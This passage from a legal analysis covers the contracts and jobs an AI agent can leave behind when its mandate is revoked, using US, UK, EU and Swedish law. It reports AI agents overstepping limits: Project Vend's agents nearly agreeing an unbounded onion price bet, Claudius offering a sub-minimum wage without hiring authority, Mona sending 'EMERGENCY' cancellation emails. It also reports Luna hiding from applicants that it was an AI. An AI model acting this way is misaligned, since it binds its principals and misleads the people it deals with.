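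Under section 173, these rules do not protect a supplier who knows, or ought to know, that the authority has ended. Kleinschmidt (2012), in *Authority of Agents*, finds similar protection across European legal systems, although in France and Switzerland the authority continues until the third party actually knows it has ended.

In all these cases, an American court would ask only whether the third party could still reasonably believe that the agent had authority. An owner therefore has more ways to give adequate notice, but less certainty that a particular notice was enough. The German rule on letters doesn't suit digital documents very well. An agent can hand back a sheet of paper, but returning a digitally signed mandate would achieve little because a supplier may keep a copy indefinitely.

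### Signals that software leaves behind

Suppliers usually notice when a human manager leaves, because somebody else answers the phone, but an AI agent's departure may change nothing they can see. In its account of an agent's lifecycle, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that revocation is harder for software than for departing staff.

A live email address is probably the clearest sign that the agent still has authority. The agent's word alone isn't enough under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*. But if the agent writes from the shop's own domain, the supplier can point to something the owner did, which was to keep the address open. The owner can stop this by closing the address.

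*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from the Syracuse University law journal JOST, says the question for an assistant on the shop's website is what the business led its customers to believe. A customer who first visits on day 35 can't know that the assistant's authority ended on day 30. They don't need past dealings to rely on, because the shop still presents the assistant as its own. The owner can't notify visitors who haven't arrived yet, so they have to take the assistant down.

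A stored payment card is weaker evidence of authority, though for small repeat purchases a wholesaler may check only that the card works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish that an action is still authorised. The principal may have revoked the permission, or another agent may already have spent the full amount.

The agent may also have appointed a sub-agent to do part of its work. Section 3.15 allows this only if the agent has actual or apparent authority to do so. Kolt notes that such authority can also exist in an emergency, when the agent can't reach the principal. If the shop's agent appointed a sub-agent to reorder stock every week, the owner might switch off the agent but leave the sub-agent running. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by requiring a sub-agent's mandate to expire no later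 than that of the agent that appointed it.

An agent's instructions can still take effect after a shutdown that looks complete. In an example from Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), the operator cancels a task, revokes the agent's access token and sees the program exit, but a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote program can still act on it. In their tests, a scheduled action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authority centrally. Two runs that also placed a barrier at the receiving service blocked the action. *Delegation Rights* (2026) likewise says that revocation should stop pending automated execution.

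If the agent queues an order on day 29 and a server sends it on day 31, after the mandate has ended, the order is hard to classify. The owner could argue that the shop ordered nothing until the mandate was over, and the supplier could reply that the agent did its part while it still had authority. The supplier will rarely need to win that argument, because it received an ordinary order from a familiar address and can probably rely on apparent authority.

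### Notice to past and future counterparties

According to Williston, people who have dealt with the agent need direct notice that its authority has ended, while a published notice is enough for people who only know of the agent. When an agent has authority for a single act, doing the act ends that authority, and the principal needn't notify anyone. An owner who had an agent buy one fridge therefore doesn't need to warn anyone, but an owner who had an agent run a shop for a month does.

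The shop's owner could notify past counterparties by writing to everyone in the agent's records from a different address and asking for a reply. The notice should give the date the agent's authority ended, the addresses and sub-agents the notice covers, and the person to contact instead. It should also state that existing orders stand, if they do, because a supplier might otherwise take it as a refusal to perform them. If the agent didn't keep good records, the owner could look through bank statements, but those would miss any supplier the shop hasn't paid yet.

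Future counterparties are harder to reach. A notice on the shop's website helps only if they look at it, and a supplier's purchasing software may not be built to do so. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that they check a live record of the agent's status. A digital signature and an expiry date show that a credential is authentic, unaltered and unexpired, but not whether the principal has since revoked it. Third parties would check the record just before relying on the credential, for example before accepting a payment, and riskier transactions could require a more recent status.

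If such checks become common, a supplier that skips one will find it harder to show that its belief was reasonable. However, Section 3.11 doesn't require a check in every case, and a status record is unlikely to help an owner whose suppliers don't know it exists. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director couldn't deploy an AI agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. A list of everyone the agent has dealt with would be easy to add to those measures.

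### If the software is only a tool

If AI agents are tools, the software never had authority that the owner could end. Contracts made before day 30 remain in force because the owner made them. A court would ask whether later messages count as the owner's own, not what the supplier believed about the software's authority.

Under UNCITRAL's rule on attribution, whether the software's actions after its authority ends are attributed to its owner would normally depend on whether the owner was still using it. An owner who tells the software to stop but leaves it connected is arguably still using it, just as someone who forgets about a scheduled email still sends it. If the owner cut off the software's access and the provider restored it by mistake, the owner has a better case that they were no longer using it.

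Telling the supplier helps the owner whether the software counts as an agent or a tool. If the owner has written that orders from the old address no longer come from the shop, the supplier can't reasonably treat the next one as the shop's order. An owner who sent no such notice may be worse off if the software is a tool, because they can't then argue that the supplier should have realised an agent's authority had ended, and may have to rely on the narrower rules about mistake.

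### Renewals, options and replaced models

Suppose that on day 20 the agent signed a one-year subscription that renews for another year unless the shop cancels. The owner ends the mandate on day 30, and eleven months later the subscription renews. The shop owes the second year's fee, because the agent accepted the renewal term while it had authority and the renewal required no further action. To avoid the fee, the owner would have to challenge the original signature, for example by arguing that the agent had authority to buy one year but not to accept automatic renewal.

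The situation is different when a contract ends unless the shop confirms it. Confirming is a new act, so if the old agent confirms after day 30, the supplier has to rely on apparent authority. In both cases the reminder may go to the agent's old mailbox, so the owner should stop the agent from sending mail but keep reading what arrives.

An option gives its holder the right to complete a deal later on fixed terms. Suppose the agent gave a wholesaler six months in which to sell the shop another 500 units at a set price, and got a discount in return. If the wholesaler uses the option in month four, the shop has to buy the units, because it committed itself when the agent granted the option. If the agent only emailed an ordinary offer on day 29, in the United States the owner can generally withdraw it by telling the wholesaler before it accepts. Ending the agent's mandate doesn't withdraw the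 offer, because the agent made it in the shop's name.

The effect of replacing the model behind an agent is less clear. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent is called Sam, and its provider installs a new model but keeps the name, mailbox and instructions. The shop remains party to its existing contracts. Suppliers still see Sam, so the apparent authority continues, much as it did when Field changed employers.

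Actual authority depends on what the "agent" is. Under section 3.07, an agent that isn't an individual generally loses its authority when it ceases to exist. If the agent is the old model, it may have ceased to exist when the provider replaced it. If the agent is the whole system of instructions, accounts and tools, the provider has replaced only part of it. The second reading seems better if the owner bought a service that regularly updates its models, since the owner's instructions haven't changed. It is less convincing if the owner spent a month testing one model and then got another without being told. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation, which would give the owner a chance to approve the new one.

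The owner might also keep the name Sam but give the new agent narrower powers. Suppliers would then reasonably assume that the new Sam can sign whatever the old one could. The owner needs to tell them about the new limits, just as an owner who ended the mandate would need to tell them that.

### Powers given as security

A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at will. Desai and Riedl quote a comment in the Restatement that makes this ability part of the principal's right of control. The main exception is a power given as security, which section 3.12 defines. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell their van if the loan isn't repaid. The lender holds that power for its own benefit, and it would be worthless if the borrower could revoke it on the day the payment fell due. Under section 3.13, the borrower therefore can't revoke it unless the parties agreed otherwise. The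 power ends when the borrower repays the loan, the lender gives it up, or using it becomes illegal or impossible.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a power in *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823). Rousmanier had borrowed money from Hunt and given him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's interest in two ships. The court held that Rousmanier couldn't have revoked the power while he was alive, but that it ended when he died because Hunt had no ownership interest in the ships themselves. The Restatement's modern rule favors lenders more, because the power survives the borrower's death if the debt does.

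The shop's agent has no power of this kind. It has lent the shop nothing, owns none of its property and uses its powers for the owner's benefit. The provider doesn't acquire such a power merely by earning a fee while the agent runs. In *Angove's*, the UK Supreme Court held that an agent's wish to keep earning commission isn't enough to make its authority irrevocable. The parties must agree that the authority is irrevocable and intend it to secure a debt owed to the agent or the agent's interest in property.

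A provider could try to meet those conditions with terms that let its software draw on the shop's account, irrevocably, until the shop has paid the fees it already owes. A court might well enforce that as security for the unpaid fees, but the owner could revoke the power once the shop had paid them. The clause also wouldn't give the software any lasting right to buy stock or sign contracts for the shop.

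## Contracts that run past the review date

The shop's contracts remain in place when the agent's mandate ends, so the owner has to decide about each one separately. Some will be worth keeping. For the rest, the owner needs to know what the shop still owes and what the other side could claim if the shop stopped performing. From here on, we assume that the contracts are binding.

### Terms that keep a contract running

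The simplest such term is a fixed duration. The supply contract lasts 24 months, so on day 30 the shop still has to take and pay for 24 deliveries, and it has no right to leave early unless a clause allows it. A supply contract with no end date usually binds the shop less, because under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every US state has adopted, either side can end it on reasonable notice.

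A minimum purchase clause commits the shop to buying at least a set quantity. If the agent agreed to buy 5,000 paper cups a year at 20 cents each and the owner needs only 2,000, the shop has committed to $600 worth of cups it doesn't need. Under a "take-or-pay" clause, it pays for the minimum whether or not it takes the cups. American courts generally see taking and paying as alternative ways to perform such a contract, so the supplier can collect the payment as a debt without first looking for another buyer.

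When a contract renews automatically, the cost of leaving it jumps the day after the notice deadline. Suppose a shop pays $100 a month for a software subscription that renews each year unless the shop gives 60 days' notice. If the owner misses the deadline by even a day, the shop is committed to another $1,200 for the second year. If the deadline falls between two review dates, the owner has to decide at the earlier review whether to cancel.

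An exclusivity promise can bind the shop without creating any debt. Suppose the agent promised to buy coffee from only one roaster for three years. If the shop stops selling coffee in good faith, it will probably owe the roaster nothing. But if it keeps selling coffee, neither the shop nor the next agent can accept a better offer. If a rival roaster is $80 a month cheaper, the promise costs the shop $2,880 over the three years. EU competition law automatically clears such promises only if they last five years or less.

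The cost of an option depends on what happens to prices. The agent in the earlier example gave a wholesaler the right to sell the shop 500 units at a set price, say $10 each, at any time in the next six months. If the market price falls to $6, the wholesaler will use the option, and the shop will pay $5,000 for goods worth $3,000. If the price rises, the wholesaler will sell to somebody else, and the shop will keep the discount it got for granting the option. An owner who wants to cancel the option on day 30 has to buy it back, probably for at least what the wholesaler expects to gain by keeping it.

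A price lock fixes the price of later deliveries and can favour either side. If the shop has locked in $10 a unit and the market price rises to $12, the supplier may be glad to release the shop from the contract. If the market price falls to $8, leaving will cost the shop about $2 for each unit it promised to buy.

### What the supplier can claim

If the owner refuses further deliveries, the shop is in breach of contract and owes damages. Courts in the United States and England aim to put the supplier in the financial position it would have been in if the shop had performed. The damages are much less than the contract price, because courts subtract the costs the supplier avoids by not delivering and anything it earns by selling the goods elsewhere.

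Suppose the supplier charges $1,000 a month, saves $700 for each month it doesn't deliver, and can't resell the goods. It loses $300 a month, so an owner who leaves before the first delivery owes 24 × $300 = $7,200. An owner who leaves after six deliveries owes 18 × $300 = $5,400. A court may reduce the sum slightly because the supplier receives two years' profit at once. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that would reduce $7,200 to roughly $6,850.

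The supplier also has to mitigate its losses, which means it can't recover those it could reasonably have avoided. If another shop would take each month's goods for $900, the supplier earns $200 a month instead of $300, and its loss falls to $100 a month.

| If the shop leaves before the first delivery and the supplier ... | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|
| cannot resell the goods | 24 × $300 = $7,200 |
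| resells each month's goods for $900 | 24 × $100 = $2,400 |
| finds a replacement customer at full price after four months | 4 × $300 = $1,200 |
| finds a new customer but could have supplied both | 24 × $300 = $7,200 |

The last row often surprises buyers. In *Neri v. Retail Marine* (1972), a customer backed out of buying a boat about six days after signing. Four months later, the dealer sold that boat to someone else at the same price. New York's highest court still awarded the dealer $2,579 for lost profit and $674 for storage and similar costs, because the dealer could have sold a boat to each customer. A wholesaler with a full warehouse can make the same argument against the shop.

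An owner who wants to leave a contract should tell the supplier quickly. In *Rockingham County v. Luten Bridge Co.* (1929), a US appeals court held that a builder who kept working on a bridge after the county had cancelled it couldn't charge for the extra work. British law can be harsher. In *White and Carter v McGregor* (1962), a Scottish garage's sales manager signed a three-year contract for advertisements on litter bins, and the garage wrote to cancel the same day because its proprietor didn't want them. The advertising firm displayed them for three years anyway and recovered the full price in the House of Lords, because it could perform the contract without the garage's cooperation. A supplier of goods needs the shop to accept them, so it could normally claim only damages.

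The owner should also compare damages with the cost of keeping the contract. If the shop can sell each $1,000 delivery for $800, it loses $200 a month by staying and $300 by leaving. Under the first row's assumptions, staying is cheaper if a delivery brings in more than $700, not counting the work of selling it.

### Agreed damages and break fees

Many contracts fix the sum in advance, for example through an agreed damages clause, which states what a party must pay if it breaks the contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, and a court will not enforce an unreasonably large one because it is a penalty. English courts are more lenient. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that such a clause fails only if the sum is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. In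 a case decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park.

If the agent had accepted a clause making all $24,000 due on cancellation, with no further deliveries, the owner would have a good argument against it, because the supplier would receive more than three times its greatest likely loss. But the owner might need a lawyer to win that argument, and the lawyer could easily cost more than the supplier would accept to settle.

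A break fee is a payment that lets a party end a contract early. If the fee were three months' payments, the shop could end the supply contract for $3,000 without breaching it. English courts don't apply the rule against penalties to a true break fee, because the shop hasn't broken any promise. American courts look more at how the clause works than at its label, so the result is harder to predict.

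The $3,000 fee is far below the $7,200 the supplier might otherwise claim, but paying it isn't always cheaper than paying damages. If the supplier finds a replacement after four months, its loss is only $1,200. The supplier's loss also shrinks by $300 a month while the fee stays the same, so once fewer than ten deliveries remain, the damages are smaller than the fee even if the supplier can't resell anything. The fee's main advantage is that the owner can read it in the contract on day 30, without having to estimate the supplier's costs or argue about its efforts to find another customer.

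### Consumer rights to cancel

People who let an agent shop for their household have extra rights, most of which businesses don't have. In the EU, someone who buys online or by phone as a consumer can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on the day of the contract for services and on the day of delivery for goods. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about this right, the period grows by up to 12 months. Since 19 June 2026, sellers who make contracts through a website or app have also had to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function.

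A 14-day right to withdraw can expire before a 30-day review. If the agent signs its user up for an online course on day 10, the right expires on day 24, but the user first looks at the records on day 30. At the review, the user can use the right only for services ordered in about the last two weeks or goods that arrived recently.

A renewal doesn't necessarily give the customer a new right to withdraw. In a 2023 case about Sofatutor, an online learning service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer whose free trial turned into a paid subscription had only one right to withdraw, provided the company had clearly explained the price at the start. German law helps more with long contracts, because standard terms can't tie a consumer to a service subscription for more than two years at first, and after that the consumer must be able to leave on a month's notice.

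The UK has a similar 14-day right to cancel online purchases. Parliament added rules for subscriptions in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, including reminders before renewal, easier cancellation and a new cooling-off period after some renewals. The government postponed the start of these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so subscribers should check that the rules applied when their contract began before relying on them.

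The United States has no general cooling-off right for online purchases. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day rule covers sales at the buyer's home and at temporary locations such as fairs. The commission's "click-to-cancel" rule would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the commission had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs, and the commission began work on a replacement in early 2026. A 2010 statute still requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a renewing subscription, obtain the consumer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. It is unclear how a seller obtains informed consent when only the consumer's AI agent has seen the terms. States such as California add their own rules on renewal notices and online cancellation.

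Even consumers can't withdraw from every contract. The traveller in OpenAI's example asked for flights from San Francisco and a hotel in London. The hotel booking would have no statutory cooling-off period, because UK law excludes accommodation booked for specific dates. For the flight, US rules require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the passenger books at least a week before departure, so the traveller would have to check the bookings by the next day.

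### Project Vend's onion contract

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how AI agents nearly agreed to a price lock. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could browse the web and had software for tracking customers and stock. A second agent, "Seymour Cash", served as chief executive and set its targets. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a human to buy anything.

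An engineer asked whether Claudius would contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set in advance. Neither agent saw a problem. Seymour Cash proposed 400 lb at $0.65, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the price had risen, the shop would pay the engineer the difference in cash, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop.

Under that plan, the shop was betting on onion prices. Seymour Cash had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80, and at $0.80 the shop would have owed $60. At $1.30 it would have owed $260, and the plan set no upper limit on the amount. The human check on purchases might not have stopped the agents from agreeing to this, because no money was due until January.

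The agents hadn't raised the plan's legality, but a colleague then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 forbids such contracts, and Seymour Cash dropped the plan. The Act's wording covers onion futures made on an exchange or under its rules, so a court might not have applied it to a private deal in an office.

Claudius also came close to hiring an employee. After a staff member reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that person to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage, offering $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum. Another colleague told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone, and it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway.

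That approval may have been a weak safeguard. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. It also doubled the number of store credits, each of which is a small obligation to supply goods later. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same model.

Project Vend shows that agents with a supervisor and decent tools could still propose a bad lasting contract, but not how often that happens. Anthropic reports the onion deal as a single episode, and many of its employees were testing the agents' judgement. Newer models may do better. The first phase reveals even less about long supply contracts, because Claudius's email tool couldn't send real messages and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

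The shop's finances improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with steady weekly profits from October 2025. An owner who looked only at those figures would probably have kept using the agents, but would not have learned about a bet that came due in January.

### Longer contracts at a Stockholm café

Andon Labs has since given an agent more freedom to deal with outsiders. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs had signed the lease itself, as it had for an earlier shop in San Francisco. But Mona arranged the electricity and, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, signed a three-year contract for it.

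The café needs electricity whoever manages it, so a three-year contract may be quite sensible as long as the café stays open, which is far from certain. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the cost of running Mona equalled or exceeded the takings. If Andon Labs closed the café now, more than two years of the electricity contract would remain. Under EU law, though, a supplier can't charge a small business more than the supplier's direct economic loss for leaving a fixed-price, fixed-term electricity contract early.

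Mona has also taken on obligations to customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a man who paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a startup that paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café received the money for the coffees before it had to provide them. At fewer than ten sales a day, 300 coffees is more than a month's trade.

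Mona was less reliable at getting out of contracts than at making them. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes Andon Labs saying that Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order it had got wrong. Once the supplier has accepted the order, such an email is only a request. Some suppliers will agree out of goodwill, but they still have to do the extra work. Willison objects that they never agreed to take part in an experiment, and he wants a human to review any outgoing action that affects other people.

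### Whether agents bargain over contract length

Walmart has used software to negotiate how much notice it must give to end a contract. Its international division had the right to end some supply contracts immediately without cause. Through Pactum AI's system, it offered to give 30, 60 or 90 days' written notice instead, in return for early-payment discounts or more time to pay. Walmart's staff chose which suppliers to approach. If the shop had a contract with 90 days' notice, it would have to take three more deliveries at $1,000 before leaving, or pay about $900 in damages if it refused them. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for some cheap, frequently bought goods within set limits, without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement.

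Researchers have paid more attention to price than to contract length. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents bargained with simulated suppliers over a business year, and a score of 0.50 meant accepting the first quote. The best model averaged 0.811 and the worst 0.596. Nearly all the models reached agreement so often that the agreement rate couldn't distinguish between them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures "duration" in supply negotiations as the number of bargaining rounds, not the length of the contract.

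*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 180,098 negotiations between AI agents, some of them over rental and employment contracts. Agents instructed to be friendly reached more deals but earned fewer points per deal. Anthropic likewise suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of Claudius's mistakes. An agent eager to agree may accept a long contract just as it accepts a high price, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the contract's length.

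Sports contracts are closer to the shop's problem. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run a simulated football club for 20 years, hiring players and renewing their contracts. Models that opened renewal talks early tended to score higher. One weaker model let a player negotiate it up from 12 million a year to 18 million, and its club also went insolvent, with wages above revenue.

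The scores in these simulations can also leave out payments due after the simulation ends. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a software company for 500 simulated days and scores them on the cash in the bank at the end. Wang and colleagues use a fuller measure, which subtracts unpaid transfer fees from a club's net worth but not the wages still due under players' contracts. A club could therefore sign an expensive player in the last season and get credit for the player's value without counting the later wages. The shop's owner would make the same mistake by looking only at the bank balance on day 30.

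## Hiring people

The shop assistant's job is the largest of the agent's four commitments, at $48,000 over 12 months. Like the supply contract, it has a monthly cost and an end date. But an employer also has many obligations to its staff that may not be written in the contract, and the assistant may have left another job to take this one.

### Duties that statute adds

A wholesaler and a shop write most of their own terms, but when a US business hires someone, the law also requires a minimum wage, overtime pay for most hourly staff, payroll taxes and, in nearly every state, insurance against injuries at work. The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes alone is 7.65% of wages, or $306 a month for the assistant, so employing the assistant for a year costs the shop at least $51,672. The worker generally can't waive these protections. California's minimum wage would have applied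 to the security officer in Project Vend whatever Claudius had offered.

A statute can also entitle a worker to more than the agreed wage. The business magazine SUCCESS reports that Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of a man it hired. California requires equal pay for substantially similar work unless the employer can justify the gap, for example by seniority or experience. Without such a reason, a woman working full time could claim $4,160 for a year, and usually an equal amount in damages.

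An employer can have duties to people it never hired. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. He claims the software discriminated by race, age and disability, and the court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action. A rejected applicant in California has three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, so a complaint about the shop's agent could arrive long after the owner has ended the agent's mandate. An owner who deletes the agent's records at the review may lose the best evidence of why the agent chose somebody else.

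A wholesaler with unsold cups can look for another buyer, but a worker often can't get back a job they have left. The worker is freer to back out, though, because courts in the United States and Britain won't order anyone to keep working for an employer, and an assistant who quits in month three will rarely have to pay much. The 12-month term therefore binds the shop more than the assistant.

### Ending the assistant's job on day 30

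Nearly every US state treats employment as "at will" unless the parties agree otherwise, which means either side can end the job at any time, without notice, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Forbidden reasons include the worker's race and a complaint about unpaid wages. Suppose the assistant started on day 20. If the agent had simply offered $4,000 a month, the owner could end the job on day 30 and owe only ten days' wages, about $1,330.

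The agent gave up that default by writing in a 12-month term. An employer can generally end a fixed-term job early only for good cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the contract allows more. The owner's disappointment with the agent isn't good cause. If the owner dismisses the assistant anyway, the shop owes the remaining wages, about $46,700, minus what the assistant earns or could reasonably have earned in a comparable job. An assistant who needs three months to find work at the same pay loses $12,000 in wages.

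The new job has to be comparable. In *Parker v. Twentieth Century-Fox* (1970), a studio cancelled a musical and offered its star a part in a western instead. She refused, and California's highest court upheld her claim to the full $750,000 fee.

The owner may have a technical defence if the contract is unwritten, because most US states won't enforce an unwritten contract that neither side could complete within a year of agreeing to it. A 12-month job that starts a week after the agent offers it by phone falls under that rule, but an email from the agent confirming the terms would probably count as writing.

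Britain has no employment at will. An employer must give at least one week's notice once someone has worked there for a month, and more after two years. In late 2026 most employees still need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to cut that period to six months and remove the cap on compensation on 1 January 2027. Employers will then need a fair reason, such as misconduct or redundancy, and a fair procedure. The shop's owner would have six review dates before the assistant qualified. British law also counts the expiry of a fixed-term contract as a dismissal, so under the new rule the owner would need a fair reason even to let the 12-month contract expire.

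Jobs are permanent by default under Swedish law. To end one, an employer needs "objective reasons", meaning either a lack of work or a serious problem with the worker's conduct or ability, and must give at least a month's notice. The main exceptions are a trial period of up to six months, which the employer can end on two weeks' notice without such a reason, and fixed-term contracts. A worker who spends more than 12 months in five years on ordinary fixed-term contracts with the same employer becomes permanent. The shop's 12-month contract ends exactly at that limit, so if a later agent extended it by a week, the job would become permanent.

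| What the agent agreed to | What the owner can do on day 30 | Likely cost beyond wages already earned |
|---|---|---|
| US: at will | End the job at once | None |
| Any of the three: 12 months, no early exit | End it only for good cause | $12,000 if the assistant needs three months to find equal pay |
| Britain: permanent, one week's notice | Give notice | About $920 |
| Sweden: six-month trial | Give two weeks' notice | About $1,850 |
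| Sweden: permanent | Give a month's notice, with an objective reason | $4,000 |

The last figure could be far higher if the employer dismissed the worker without an objective reason. A Swedish court can declare the dismissal invalid, and an employer that still refuses to take back a recently hired worker owes six months' wages, which is $24,000 here. Closing the shop would count as a lack of work, which is an objective reason, but replacing the agent wouldn't as long as the shop still needed an assistant.

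If an agent hires someone without specifying how long the job will last, the job is at-will in Ohio but permanent in Stockholm. Using an American offer letter for a Swedish hire could therefore commit the agent's principal to much more than the letter suggests. An owner in Britain or Sweden can end their obligations to staff more easily by selling the whole shop, because the staff normally move to the buyer on their existing terms. In the United States, the buyer can usually choose whom to keep.

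### Job offers withdrawn before work starts

Suppose instead that the assistant accepts on day 20 but isn't due to start until day 40. If the 12-month contract is already binding, an owner who withdraws on day 30 breaks it and owes damages as before. If the job is at-will, the assistant has no such claim, because the shop could have dismissed them on their first morning. Some American courts still award compensation if the worker relied on the offer.

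In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), the chief pharmacist at a Minnesota health organisation offered John Grouse a job by phone. Grouse accepted, resigned from the drugstore where he worked and turned down another offer. The chief pharmacist couldn't get any of the favourable references the organisation required, and hired somebody else. Grouse learned this when he called to say he was ready to start. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that he could recover what he had lost by leaving his old job and declining the other one.

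On that measure, an assistant who gave up a job at $3,500 a month and needs four months to find another at the same pay has lost $14,000. If the new job had begun, the shop might have been able to end it a day later without owing anything. Group Health objected to this inconsistency, and the court replied that a worker dismissed soon after starting might sometimes have a claim too.

Other courts have been less generous. In *White v. Roche Biomedical Laboratories* (1992), a federal court in South Carolina reasoned that nobody can reasonably rely on the offer of a job that the employer could end at will. A California appeals court, however, sided with Minnesota in *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004). It let a manager claim future wages from the at-will job he had resigned, but ordered a new trial on the amount because the estimate of his earnings up to retirement was too speculative.

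In Britain an accepted job offer is usually already a contract, though damages for withdrawing it often cover only the notice period. Swedish law treats the withdrawal of an accepted offer much like a dismissal. An owner who discovers the agent's offer at a review therefore needs to know whether the candidate has accepted it. The owner also needs to know whether the candidate has resigned from another job, because a candidate who hears of the owner's doubts before resigning loses much less.

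### Luna's staff at Andon Market

Andon Labs has published an unusually detailed account of how its AI agent, Luna, hired people and then recommended letting one of them go. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and "gave it to an AI to do whatever it wanted with it", in the words of its launch post (quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna got $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

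Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it thought that disclosing this would confuse candidates and put off good ones. An applicant could therefore have quit another job without knowing that the manager who hired them was an AI.

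The staff's legal employer was Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written as Luna two weeks after the opening, claims that the agent will "own the outcomes" and describes any failure of the shop as the agent's own. But the landlord and the staff would have to seek their money from Andon Labs. The same post answers a question about whether Luna could fire anyone with "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly."

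Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Japanese news site TechFeed, summarising a report in The Decoder, says that Luna formally recorded only six of these and let the other 11 pass. On one shift the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The worker also bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*).

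Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Its staff told Luna to search for it and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna found the rules but at first proposed only a spoken warning. A researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal talks and a written warning. Luna then read the full history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it.

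The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs wrote, "We had to remind her to act." Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier. If an agent forgets its own rules, its principal can end up paying for work after the contract would have allowed the principal to stop.

The handbook could have caused a different problem if Luna had remembered only half of it. In *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a bank had to follow the disciplinary steps in its staff handbook, and upheld an award of $27,675 to a loan officer the bank had dismissed without following them. Employers therefore usually add a line saying the handbook isn't a contract. An agent that writes its own handbook may leave that line out, and the next manager, human or AI, would then have to follow a procedure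 they had never seen.

### Seven models on the same worker

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven AI models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal every time and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did, so at most 16 of the 21 runs ended in that recommendation. More capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose it in 20% of runs.

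The models agreed far more on whom to hire as a replacement. In all 21 runs, they recommended a candidate who had changed jobs often and who, Barmann notes, had missed the first interview. When Andon Labs reminded them of the previous worker's conduct, they called for checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. In the real shop, Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway, and again recommended hiring, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. The candidate didn't get the job because Andon Labs had by then required at least one confirmed reference.

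In these replays the models were more willing to hire a worker than to let one go, which is a problem for a principal who wants to be free to stop at a review. But the replays cover one worker and one applicant at one shop, and Luna reached its own recommendation only after people had steered it there. The replays are better evidence that an agent should finish its reference checks before it makes an offer, since the candidate in *Grouse* resigned while his were still outstanding.

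### Who carries the shop's wages and lease

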